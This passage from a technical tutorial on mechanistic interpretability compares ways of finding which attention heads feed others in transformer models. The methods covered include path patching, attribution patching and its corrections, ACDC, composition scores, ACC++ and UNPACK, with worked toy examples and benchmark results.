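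The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. With both changes, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. Accuracy was 81.5 percent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 percent when they changed only the negative mover head.

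The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong ones, so these figures do not show that the model could nearly solve the task by itself. The experiment tests whether the later heads respond to a correct signal as they do on the indirect object task. The result for the negative mover is weak evidence of this, since that head acts on the output directly. The result for the inhibition heads is stronger evidence because the mover heads' attention changed as predicted, falling by an average of 8.7 percent on the wrong colours and rising by 2.7 percent on the right one. One inhibition head also affects the output directly, but too weakly to explain the whole improvement.

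Merullo and colleagues also compared the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both. A high overlap is not always meaningful, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks in five newer models and found that, with one common search method, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent of their components on average. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Those circuits consisted largely of MLPs, whereas the 78 percent counts only heads. Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap with other tasks in GPT-2 medium. For example, only 3 of the 18 components used to complete a range of years also belonged to the indirect object circuit.

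The overlap also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in the indirect object task were also in the top ten for the colour task, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Five of the ten indirect object heads in XL still acted as movers or negative movers on the colour task, so a head can keep its function across tasks without being equally important to both.

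## Faster searches with gradients and automatic pruning

Path patching every edge is slow even in GPT-2 small, which has 28,512 edges between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about 1.5 million edges, so testing them all would take three million runs for each pair of prompts. Smaller units make the problem worse. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects at once from gradients, or let a program discard unimportant edges as it works back from the output, and the two approaches combine well.

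### Estimating an edge from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda describes in *Attribution Patching*, replaces each intervention with a linear estimate. Let M be the logit difference, treated as a function of the vector x that one input of the receiver reads. Patching the edge from sender i changes x by δ = o_i′ − o_i, the sender's counterfactual output minus its original one. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

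M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + δ · ∇M(x)

The gradient ∇M(x) measures how fast M changes with each entry of x, so the estimated drop in the logit difference is −δ · ∇M(x). A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces this gradient at every input of every head. After one run on each prompt and one backward pass, scoring each edge takes only a dot product. Nanda estimates that this makes testing every head at every position in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster on a 100-token prompt.

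*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses this estimate to rank all the edges in a model, a method it calls edge attribution patching. The score approximates the effect of one edge if the gradient is taken at the receiver's input, but the sender's total effect if it is taken at the sender's output, because that gradient includes every later route. Since δ contains only the sender's own change, the edge score corresponds to path patching with the MLPs frozen.

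The scores of all the edges leaving a sender sum exactly to the estimated effect of replacing that sender everywhere. But true effects do not add up in this way, so some of the estimates must be wrong.

### Why saturated attention hides important edges

In the earlier toy case for path patching, head A adds 2 and head P adds 1 to a receiver's lead s in attention score, and the receiver contributes 4 tanh(s/2) to the logit difference. At s = 3, the gradient of this contribution with respect to s is 0.36. Patching A's edge lowers s by 2, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.72, but the true drop is 1.77. For P's edge, the estimate is 0.36 and the true drop is 0.57.

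The softmax causes the error. At s = 3 the receiver already gives the right position 95 percent of its attention, so a slightly smaller lead would hardly matter, and the gradient measures only the effect of such small changes. Removing A's whole contribution moves the receiver to a steeper part of the curve. The error grows as attention gets sharper. If the lead were 6 and all of it came from A, the gradient would be about 0.02 and the estimated effect 0.12, while the actual effect of patching the edge would be 3.98. Screening by gradient could therefore discard the one sender that controls the head.

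Working in the other direction produces overestimates. On the counterfactual prompt, s is 0 and the gradient is 2, so the estimated gain from restoring A's edge is 4, but the actual gain is 3.05. Overestimates can also occur when the search starts from the original prompt. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that estimated edge effects were only weakly related to the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

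Kramár and colleagues studied the edges' endpoints, such as whole queries and keys, and found many serious underestimates in Pythia-12B. Their improved method, AtP\*, makes two changes:

- For a query or key, it recomputes the attention weights with the counterfactual value and applies the gradient only to the change in the weights. In the toy case this is exact, because the receiver's contribution is linear in its weights. For all queries and keys together, the extra work is less than two ordinary runs.
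- It repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averages the absolute estimates. This helps when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the true effects are 1.0 and −0.8 but the gradient puts the second at −1.0, the ordinary estimate is zero. The cost is one more backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues still treat the result as a shortlist, and patch the highest-ranked components for real.

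A researcher who has already chosen a receiver head can avoid the softmax by taking the gradient of the head's attention score instead of the gradient of the logit difference. The score is linear in the query, so the estimate for a direct edge into the query is exact apart from layer normalisation. However, the estimate does not show whether the change in attention affects the answer.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

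Another remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the original and counterfactual values. In the toy case, the average gradient between s = 3 and s = 1 is 0.89, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the true effect, 1.77. With enough points, this always works for a single edge, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. With only five evenly spaced points, using the rule in the next paragraph, the estimate is 1.54.

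Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, built this idea, known as integrated gradients, into edge attribution patching. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and compute

score = δ · (1/m) Σ_k ∇M(x_k), for k = 1 to m

where x_k is what the receiver reads when the model runs on a blend with k/m of the original prompt. They use m = 5, so the method takes roughly five times as long as a single gradient but still scores every edge together.

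However, blending the embeddings changes every component at once, not just the edge being scored. If the lead in the toy case falls steadily from 3 to 0 as the prompts blend, the average gradient is 1.21. A's edge then scores 2.41 and P's scores 1.21. The scores add up to 3.62, the full effect of removing both, but neither matches its own path-patching result. These scores are therefore better for choosing a set of edges than for measuring a single edge.

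Hanna and colleagues used the scores to choose circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, then gave every edge outside the circuit its counterfactual value. Circuits from the averaged gradients preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from single gradients. Circuits chosen by exact patching sometimes preserved it even better.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. At the original prompt the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary attribution patching scores every edge zero. A related method, relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains, it keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a signal whose total is conserved from one layer to the next.

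### Pruning backward from the output

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the patching itself, with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with every edge in place and visit the components in reverse order, from the output towards the embedding.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the sender's contribution with its counterfactual value and run the model.
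3. If the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently, so that it keeps its counterfactual value in all later tests. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until no untested edges remain. The surviving edges form the circuit.

ACDC uses real interventions, so saturation does not distort individual measurements, but the order of the tests can change the result. Suppose the threshold in the toy case is a drop of 2. If ACDC tests A's edge first, removing it causes a drop of 1.77, so ACDC discards it. Removing P's edge then causes a further drop of 1.85, so ACDC discards that too, even though the total drop is 3.62. If ACDC tests P's edge first, the drop is only 0.57 and ACDC discards it, but removing A's edge would then cause a drop of 3.05, so ACDC keeps A's edge. A lower threshold avoids this problem but produces a larger circuit. Repeating the search with several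 thresholds and in a different order is a sensible check.

ACDC recovered most of the components and connections that earlier researchers had found by hand, but it needs a run for each edge it tests, which becomes very slow in large models. Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. On the docstring task, using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than attribution patching alone. They recommend this order, which saves most of the runs, but ACDC can't restore an edge that the gradient estimate has already removed.

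### Second-order corrections

The Taylor expansion can be taken one step further. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient itself changes. They never need the whole matrix, because differentiating a second time along δ gives Hδ directly. When δ is large, they divide it into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. The toy case shows what each version gains:

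| Estimated drop in the logit difference | A's edge | P's edge |
|---|---|---|
| True value, from path patching | 1.77 | 0.57 |
| Gradient at s = 3 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Gradient averaged over five points on that edge | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Second-order correction in one step | 1.38 | 0.52 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 1.76 | 0.57 |

Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate also gives a reliability score. It is 0.91 for A's edge and 0.45 for P's, both above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang suggest being suspicious. In the extreme case with a lead of 6, one correction step raises the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.47, far short of 3.98, but the score is about 3, so it still flags the estimate as unreliable.

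A real example is head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, one of the two previous-token heads in the indirect object circuit (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head). Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked it 27th. A search that kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it, along with part of the explanation of how the induction heads find their target. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

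| Heads kept | Share of the true top heads found by attribution patching | Share found after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

Attribution patching already found most of the important heads here, so the correction matters mainly near the cut-off. The results also vary a lot between models and tasks. For the five most important components on the indirect object task, the average error in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.8 percent to 8.4 percent with one step and 3.5 percent with five. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced it only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent. In Pythia-410M on the indirect object task, one step raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, while five steps lowered it to 18.0 percent.

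The reliability score produces many false alarms. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score is acceptable for deciding which estimates to measure again, but not for discarding a component.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

A researcher can also patch some components and measure the error in their estimates, instead of computing a correction from derivatives. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's total error, and that a component's estimate tended to be wrong in the same way across prompts.

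The Guided-AP method first patches a sample of components with both high and low estimates. It then shifts all the untested estimates by the sample's median error and uses the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because calculating the shift from the largest estimates alone gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine settings.

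They also learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual completion, but increased it by 52 percent on the indirect object task in one Qwen model. Where the correction helped, it saved computing time overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an ordinary study with a few hundred pairs, patching the highest-ranked candidates is a safer use of computing time. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for a researcher who only wants a shortlist.

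### Ranking heads without counterfactual prompts

All the methods so far need a counterfactual prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without one by comparing gradients across paraphrases of the same task. They use gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations:

1. For each of 100 examples, average the gradient over five paraphrases, which suppresses whatever depends on the wording.
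2. Within each layer, separately for attention and MLPs, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the variation among the 100 averaged gradients.
3. Score each head by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the gradients of its whole block point the same way.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching methods, and sometimes better. On the indirect object task, the top ten heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, as did the top ten from the averaged-gradient method. Simpler summaries of the same gradients, such as their size, did much worse, so the shared directions seem to carry the useful information.

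This is a promising way to identify candidate senders when a good counterfactual is hard to write, but it does not find edges. It scores each head using only that head's value and output matrices, so the score doesn't show which later head reads the result, or whether it does so through its query, key or value. The researchers still needed counterfactual prompts to test the rankings.

### How the methods compare on benchmarks

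Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, compares methods by the circuits they select. It builds circuits of increasing size from each method's highest-scoring edges, gives every other edge its counterfactual value, and calculates the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. One of its two metrics is the average distance of this share from 1 across all the sizes, so 0 is best. The other is the average share itself, which can exceed 1 because leaving out harmful components can raise the logit difference above the full model's.

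*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for newer entries. One improves the selection of edges from averaged gradients, partly by removing edges whose scores change sign when the training examples are resampled. Another averages the scores of four methods. A third, *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), tests whole paths from the embedding to the output, so that an edge's score doesn't include the effects of other routes that share it.

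The table gives the first metric, where lower is better. The figures for exact patching come from Mueller and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averaged gradients, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
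| Averaged gradients, improved selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The methods perform almost equally on this task in GPT-2 small, so success there is weak evidence for a new method. Averaging the gradients makes a clear difference for Qwen on the indirect object task but not on multiple choice.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly in Qwen, given that the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. They also point out that exact patching scores each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together, as with the two edges in the toy case. A method can therefore choose a better circuit without scoring any single edge more accurately.

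A method can still be accurate on single edges and also find good circuits. Zhang and Wang tested their five-step correction on the same benchmark, applying it to each edge in isolation. It outperformed both edge attribution patching and averaged gradients on both metrics in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect object task.

These scores also depend on how the benchmark replaces the edges outside the circuit. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, a different replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. Identifying the important heads is also much easier than reliably determining which head feeds which, so a circuit can contain the right heads with the wrong connections. At one setting, Brunello and colleagues' method found 97.5 percent of the components in Wang and colleagues' indirect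 object circuit but only 47.6 percent of its edges.

### When to confirm an edge with path patching

A researcher can use an unconfirmed edge to decide where to look next, but should path-patch every edge in the final explanation. Confirming 50 edges on 200 pairs of prompts takes about 20,400 runs, compared with 11.4 million for testing all the edges between heads in GPT-2 small.

Checking only the highest scores removes false positives but cannot reveal what the screen missed. Some edges with low scores therefore deserve a test too:

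- edges just below the cut-off, where head 4.11 would have been lost
- edges with a reliability score above 0.3
- edges into a query or key whose head changes its attention greatly between the two prompts, although none of its senders scores highly
- edges whose effect changes sign between prompts, since these can average out to nothing (how circuits vary with the input is a separate problem)

The third case is the typical sign of saturation, and recognising it requires only the attention patterns from the two runs already done for the screen.

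No one can check all the discarded edges individually, so a claim that nothing else feeds the head needs a different test. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components that their screen ranked low, and use the results to put a likely upper limit on the size of any missed effect. The same approach works for edges into one receiver. If repeatedly patching random groups of the discarded edges leaves the receiver's attention and output almost unchanged, a large missed sender is unlikely. If one group has a clear effect, repeatedly halving it and testing each half will usually lead to the edge responsible.

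## Finding a head's inputs from the weights and a single run

Path patching and most gradient methods need a counterfactual prompt. Their results depend on which one the researcher chooses, and some texts have no natural counterfactual. A receiver's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it reads, so a researcher can also look for senders that write in those directions. Some methods use only the weights, and others also use the activations from one ordinary run.

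### Composition scores

Everything a sender head writes passes through its W_OV matrix, and the receiver reads it through W_QK or through a W_OV matrix of its own. Multiplying the sender's matrix by the receiver's therefore gives a measure of how well the two fit together. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score, which uses the Frobenius norm ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

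| Route | Composition score |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
| K-composition | ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
| V-composition | ‖W′_OV W_OV‖ / (‖W′_OV‖ ‖W_OV‖) |

Here W_OV belongs to the sender, and W_QK and W′_OV belong to the receiver. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of large weights and keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the sender writes only in directions the receiver doesn't read.

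Even unrelated heads score above 0, because two sets of directions in the same space nearly always overlap a little. If a sender's output directions were random, its typical score would be 1/√D (0.036 for GPT-2 small), where D is the number of entries in the stream. The highest possible score is often low too. If a receiver reads 64 directions equally strongly, no sender can score above 1/√64, or 0.125, so 0.08 would be a high score. A score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the scores of random matrices of the same shape.

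Composition scores require no text, so a researcher can calculate them for every pair of heads in a model. They therefore measure what a sender could pass on, whether or not it does so on a given prompt. Suppose a head writes names along one direction and dates along another, equally strongly, and a receiver's key reads only the first. The K-composition score is 0.71, far above chance. The score is still 0.71 on a prompt with dates but no names, even though the sender adds nothing to the receiver's key there. Even on a prompt with names, the sender may attend to some other token, or a head in between may erase what it wrote.

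A low score doesn't rule a sender out either. If an MLP converts the sender's signal into a different direction on the way to the receiver, the score can be no better than chance even though the receiver depends on the signal.

### Why one run is not enough by itself

The obvious improvement is to run the model once and calculate how much each earlier head's actual output adds to the receiver's attention score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) explains that this rarely gives a clear answer because most earlier heads write something into each receiver's query or key space. Some overlap is expected by chance, since a receiver in GPT-2 small reads 64 of the 768 dimensions, and a vector pointing in a random direction has about 29 percent of its length inside a space of that size.

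They illustrate the problem with two Name Movers from the indirect object circuit, heads 9.9 and 10.0. They measured how much every earlier head added to these two heads' scores through the final token. Many earlier heads had high values, and the S-Inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching did not stand out.

### Singular-vector tracing

Franco and Crovella's solution is to ignore most of the directions a receiver can read and keep only those it is using at the moment. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, writes W_QK as a sum of 64 simple pieces:

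W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each piece pairs a direction u_k on the query side with a direction v_k on the key side, and σ_k is its strength. The u directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v directions. The attention score splits in the same way:

score(d,s) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x(d)) (v_k · x(s)) / √64

A term is large only if the destination has a large component along u_k and the source has one along v_k. On real prompts, a few large positive terms usually account for the score while the rest roughly cancel. To separate them, Franco and Crovella find the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less, treat it as noise and keep the others. If the terms were 10, 6, 3, 1, −1 and −4, the noise would be the last four, which sum to −1. The remaining two sum to 16, close to the full score of 15.

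In GPT-2 small, this typically left 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three, both on the indirect object task and on unrelated text. The number of terms also fits what each head does. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses a single term, and the S-Inhibition head 8.6 uses about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, presumably because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them in many respects. The method filters out the least for heads like this.

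The last step is to measure what each earlier head i writes along the remaining directions, at the destination and at the source:

c_i(d) = Σ_k √σ_k u_k · o_i(d)

c_i(s) = Σ_k √σ_k v_k · o_i(s)

The sums include only the terms the filter kept. Head 8.6 then stood out clearly among the heads feeding the final token for both Name Movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for Name Mover 9.9. All three are S-Inhibition heads.

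A model's features have no obvious reason to line up with singular vectors, which are a mathematical convenience, but Franco and Crovella offer a partial explanation. Of all single-piece matrices of a given size, the one that gives a particular pair of vectors the highest score has two directions that match those vectors. Training a head to attend to that pair may therefore push a singular direction towards each vector. However, features don't have to be perpendicular to each other as singular vectors do, so Franco and Crovella expect a feature to be spread over a few singular vectors more often than to match just one. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports experiments and mathematical results supporting this alignment for features that the model represents as directions.

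### A trace of the indirect object task

Franco and Crovella applied the method to 256 indirect object prompts, tracing backwards from the Name Movers. They traced a head only where it gave more than half its attention to one token, and ignored attention to the first token of the text, where heads tend to attend when they have nothing useful to move. At each step they left out the MLPs and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that accounted for 70 percent of the total contribution.

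After Franco and Crovella filtered their trace to its most frequent edges, it contained 69 percent of the heads in the published circuit, but only 52 percent of its heads were in that circuit. Some of the others may be false positives, since Franco and Crovella think their rule for discarding noise may be too permissive. Others may be real senders that path patching missed or that the original study did not look for. For example, Wang and colleagues never traced the inputs to the Name Movers' keys. Franco and Crovella did, and their results indicate that heads very early in the model add the features the Name Movers use to recognise the indirect object.

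To test an edge, Franco and Crovella removed only the part of the sender's output that lay along the receiver's chosen directions. They removed it either at the receiver's input alone or in the stream, where every later component could respond. Nearly all the tested edges lowered the logit difference when removed and raised it when doubled. As a control, they removed the same number of the receiver's other singular directions. The changes to the stream were tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the vectors before and after, so the interventions are unlikely to have broken the model, a common worry with ablation.

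The two versions sometimes gave different results. Removing the signals that heads 0.9 and 0.11 send to later heads had a large effect when done in the stream, but a smaller one when done only at the receivers. Franco and Crovella take this as a sign that the model has redundant routes.

### Which signals cause the attention

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the inputs that cause a head to attend where it does, because the size of a contribution does not show whether the head would have attended elsewhere without it. When a head attends from token d to token s, the method, called attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace of the stream such that the head would not have attended to s if those components had not written in that subspace.

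The softmax makes this hard to solve, because the attention weight is not a simple sum of contributions. The poster for this work, Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaces the weight with a linear quantity called relative attention:

relative attention(d,s) = score(d,s) − average of score(d,j) over all other positions j

If s receives more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive, so removing contributions until relative attention falls to zero guarantees that s no longer gets more than an equal share. Because relative attention is linear, it divides exactly among the singular directions and among the senders.

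The drawback of this guarantee is that the method can remove far more than it needs to. Suppose three positions have scores of 6, 2 and −10, so the first receives 98 percent of the attention. If removing one sender lowers the first score to 0, that position's share drops to 12 percent, well below a third. But its relative attention is still 4, so the search would continue and add senders that made no difference to where the head attended.

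The poster nonetheless reports that the subspaces were consistently small and that removing the signals affected the model's performance. The method also found signals that direct attention to the first token. These are in the source token in GPT-2 small and in the destination token in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The 2024 trace ignored attention to the first token, so it left out part of how heads are controlled.

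### ACC++

The 2026 version of the method, ACC++, works with the true attention weight. Franco and colleagues also define the candidates more narrowly. A candidate signal is one component's output along one singular direction, so a tenth-layer head in GPT-2 small has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates at its destination. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a receiver and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
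2. List the candidate signals at the destination, or at the source positions.
3. Rank them by their estimated contribution to the attention weight, using integrated gradients (the averaging of gradients along a path that also improves attribution patching).
4. Remove them one at a time from the top of the ranking, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

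The removed signals are the receiver's inputs. They are not necessarily the smallest possible set, because the ranking is fixed before the removals begin.

Repeating the search for each sender's own attention gives a circuit for a single prompt. The circuits are much smaller than those from the 2025 method:

| Task and model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
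| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Number greater than another, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Although this circuit is smaller than the older ones, removing the listed signals is still enough to redirect the attention, so most of the older circuits' edges were unnecessary for that purpose. Most of the listed signals use only one singular direction.

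Tracing each prompt separately can reveal differences that an average would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the indirect object task fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Name Mover 9.9 was in both groups but received very different signals. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final token. When the indirect object comes first, the signals reflect more general features of the sentence's structure. This fits the earlier evidence that the position signal depends on name order, and suggests that 9.9 finds the right name differently in each order. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead grouped by the wording of the sentence.

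The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the edges, because a language model both wrote and graded them. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the descriptions fit the signal's activating text better than random text, compared with only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

ACC++ can identify an MLP as a sender but can't trace what caused the MLP to write its signal. For example, Gemma-2 2B correctly completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, an MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". The head then brings back "Austin" from that position. The trace doesn't explain how the MLP came to write its signal, which is a central part of the computation.

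### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present a method, UNPACK, that continues through MLPs. It treats attention weights and neuron activations as fixed at the values they had in the run, which turns the rest of the model into sums that can pass credit backwards:

1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the answer's logit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the source positions according to how much each supplied of what the head wrote. Divide an MLP's credit among its neurons in the same way.
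3. Split each source position's credit equally between the head's query, key and value, and divide each third among the earlier components. For an MLP, divide each neuron's credit among the components that activated it.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

In the third step, an earlier component i receives credit in proportion to its share of the following quantities:

| Branch | Component i's part |
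|---|---|
| Query | o_i(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s) |
| Key | x(d)ᵀ W_QK o_i(s) |
| Value | (W_V o_i(s)) · (W_V x(s)) |

To find the senders of a particular receiver, the researcher starts at that head instead of at the answer. UNPACK can rank the senders within a head's query branch, but it can't show whether the head depends more on its query or its key, because the equal split between branches is chosen rather than measured.

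Dividing credit in proportion to contributions also gives shares that are too large when the contributions nearly cancel. If two senders contribute 10 and −9, the total is 1, so their shares are 10 and −9 times the available credit, and the excess grows at every step. UNPACK limits this by never dividing by less than 80 percent of the sum of the absolute values. The shares then become 0.66 and −0.59, which are more sensible but no longer add up to 1. Without this limit, UNPACK's scores for individual input tokens performed close to chance in a test.

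Chen and colleagues checked the ranking of senders on 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head of the expected type:

| Receiver and branch | Expected senders | Share of searches that found them | Rank without layer 0 heads | Rank with layer 0 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers, query | S-Inhibition | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Name Movers, key | S-Inhibition | 48% | 10 | 21 |
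| S-Inhibition, value | Duplicate-token | 95% (100% with layer 0) | 1 | 1 |
| S-Inhibition, value | Induction | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction, key | Previous-token | 98% | 3 | 7 |

In the first two rows, the S-Inhibition heads rank high in the branch where path patching had found their effect and much lower in the other, so UNPACK is not just selecting heads that are important everywhere. Taking the best-ranked head of each type is a lenient test, though. For example, on a task about completing a range of years, published work identifies six heads that feed the MLP in layer 8. With layer 0 excluded, the best of them ranked 2nd and the worst 31st.

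A separate test on five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, used a simpler score that needs no backward pass. For attention, the score is the standard deviation, across source positions, of what a component adds to the receiver's attention scores, so a component that adds the same amount at every position scores zero. Chen and colleagues added up each component's scores over all later heads, then removed its output from the input of every later attention layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They did the same for MLPs with a corresponding score.

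Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model. These correlations are strong, but they compare totals over all receivers. A component's total could be right even if the scores for its individual edges were wrong, so this test gives little evidence that any single edge's score is correct.

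### Contribution and causal effect

The layer 0 heads in the ranking table point to a general problem with reading a head's inputs from a single run. These heads receive a great deal of credit on nearly every prompt. To find out whether the credit had anything to do with the task, Chen and colleagues compared the indirect object prompts with matched prompts containing three different names, so that no name repeats. The table shows how much of the credit entering each group of receivers went to a particular sender:

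| Receivers | Sender | A name repeats | No name repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 8.6 (S-Inhibition) | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| S-Inhibition heads | 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| S-Inhibition heads | 5.5 (induction) | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| S-Inhibition heads | 0.1 (duplicate-token) | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| S-Inhibition heads | 0.11 (not in the published circuit) | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Induction heads | 4.11 (previous-token) | 2.92% | 0.46% |

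Credit to most of the known senders falls sharply when the task is removed, while credit to the layer 0 heads stays about the same or rises. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer 0 heads act like a bias term, a constant that the model adds to every prompt. The method may be part of the reason, because the key branch divides up the score at one position without subtracting what a sender adds at the competing positions, so a head that raises every score equally still gets credit.

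A contribution is a sender's share of something the model computed on one run, whereas a causal effect is the change that follows from altering the sender. The effect depends on the kind of alteration. If a head writes the same vector on both prompts, removing it can change the model's output, but patching in its vector from the other prompt does not. Head 0.11 could be an example. The contribution credited to it hardly changes between the two kinds of prompt, yet removing its signals was one of the interventions that clearly affected performance in Franco and Crovella's trace. A sender that "acts like a bias" is therefore not specific to the task, but removing it may still hurt performance.

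Stable credit also does not prove that a sender is irrelevant to the task. Head 0.1 belongs to the published circuit, but its credit rises when no name repeats. A head can write different information on the two prompts in vectors of similar size, and the amount of credit does not reflect that difference. A sharp fall in credit, however, is good evidence that a sender responds to the task.

This comparison also needs a second prompt, so the method still partly depends on counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues had no suitable matched prompt for the year-range task, so they could not make this check there. They describe their method as a complement to interventions. A reasonable procedure is to use UNPACK or ACC++ to list likely senders on the prompt of interest, then path-patch the ones that matter to the explanation.

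### Combining weights with interventions in a study of persuasion

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a composition score in this supporting role in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four open models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In Llama-3 8B, one attention head (head 24 in layer 17) had by far the largest influence on whether the model switched. This "decision head" attends from the end of the prompt to one of the four options and copies that option's identity. Restoring only its original attention pattern raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 points, nearly as much as restoring its whole output (47.3 points).

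The persuasive passage must therefore change where the head attends. Sun and colleagues looked for a single direction in the option tokens that determines which option the head attends to, by fitting the simplest possible approximation to the head's W_QK on examples of the task. Increasing an option's component along this direction, called u below, made the model choose that option more often. Since the direction is on the key side, they next asked which earlier heads write along it.

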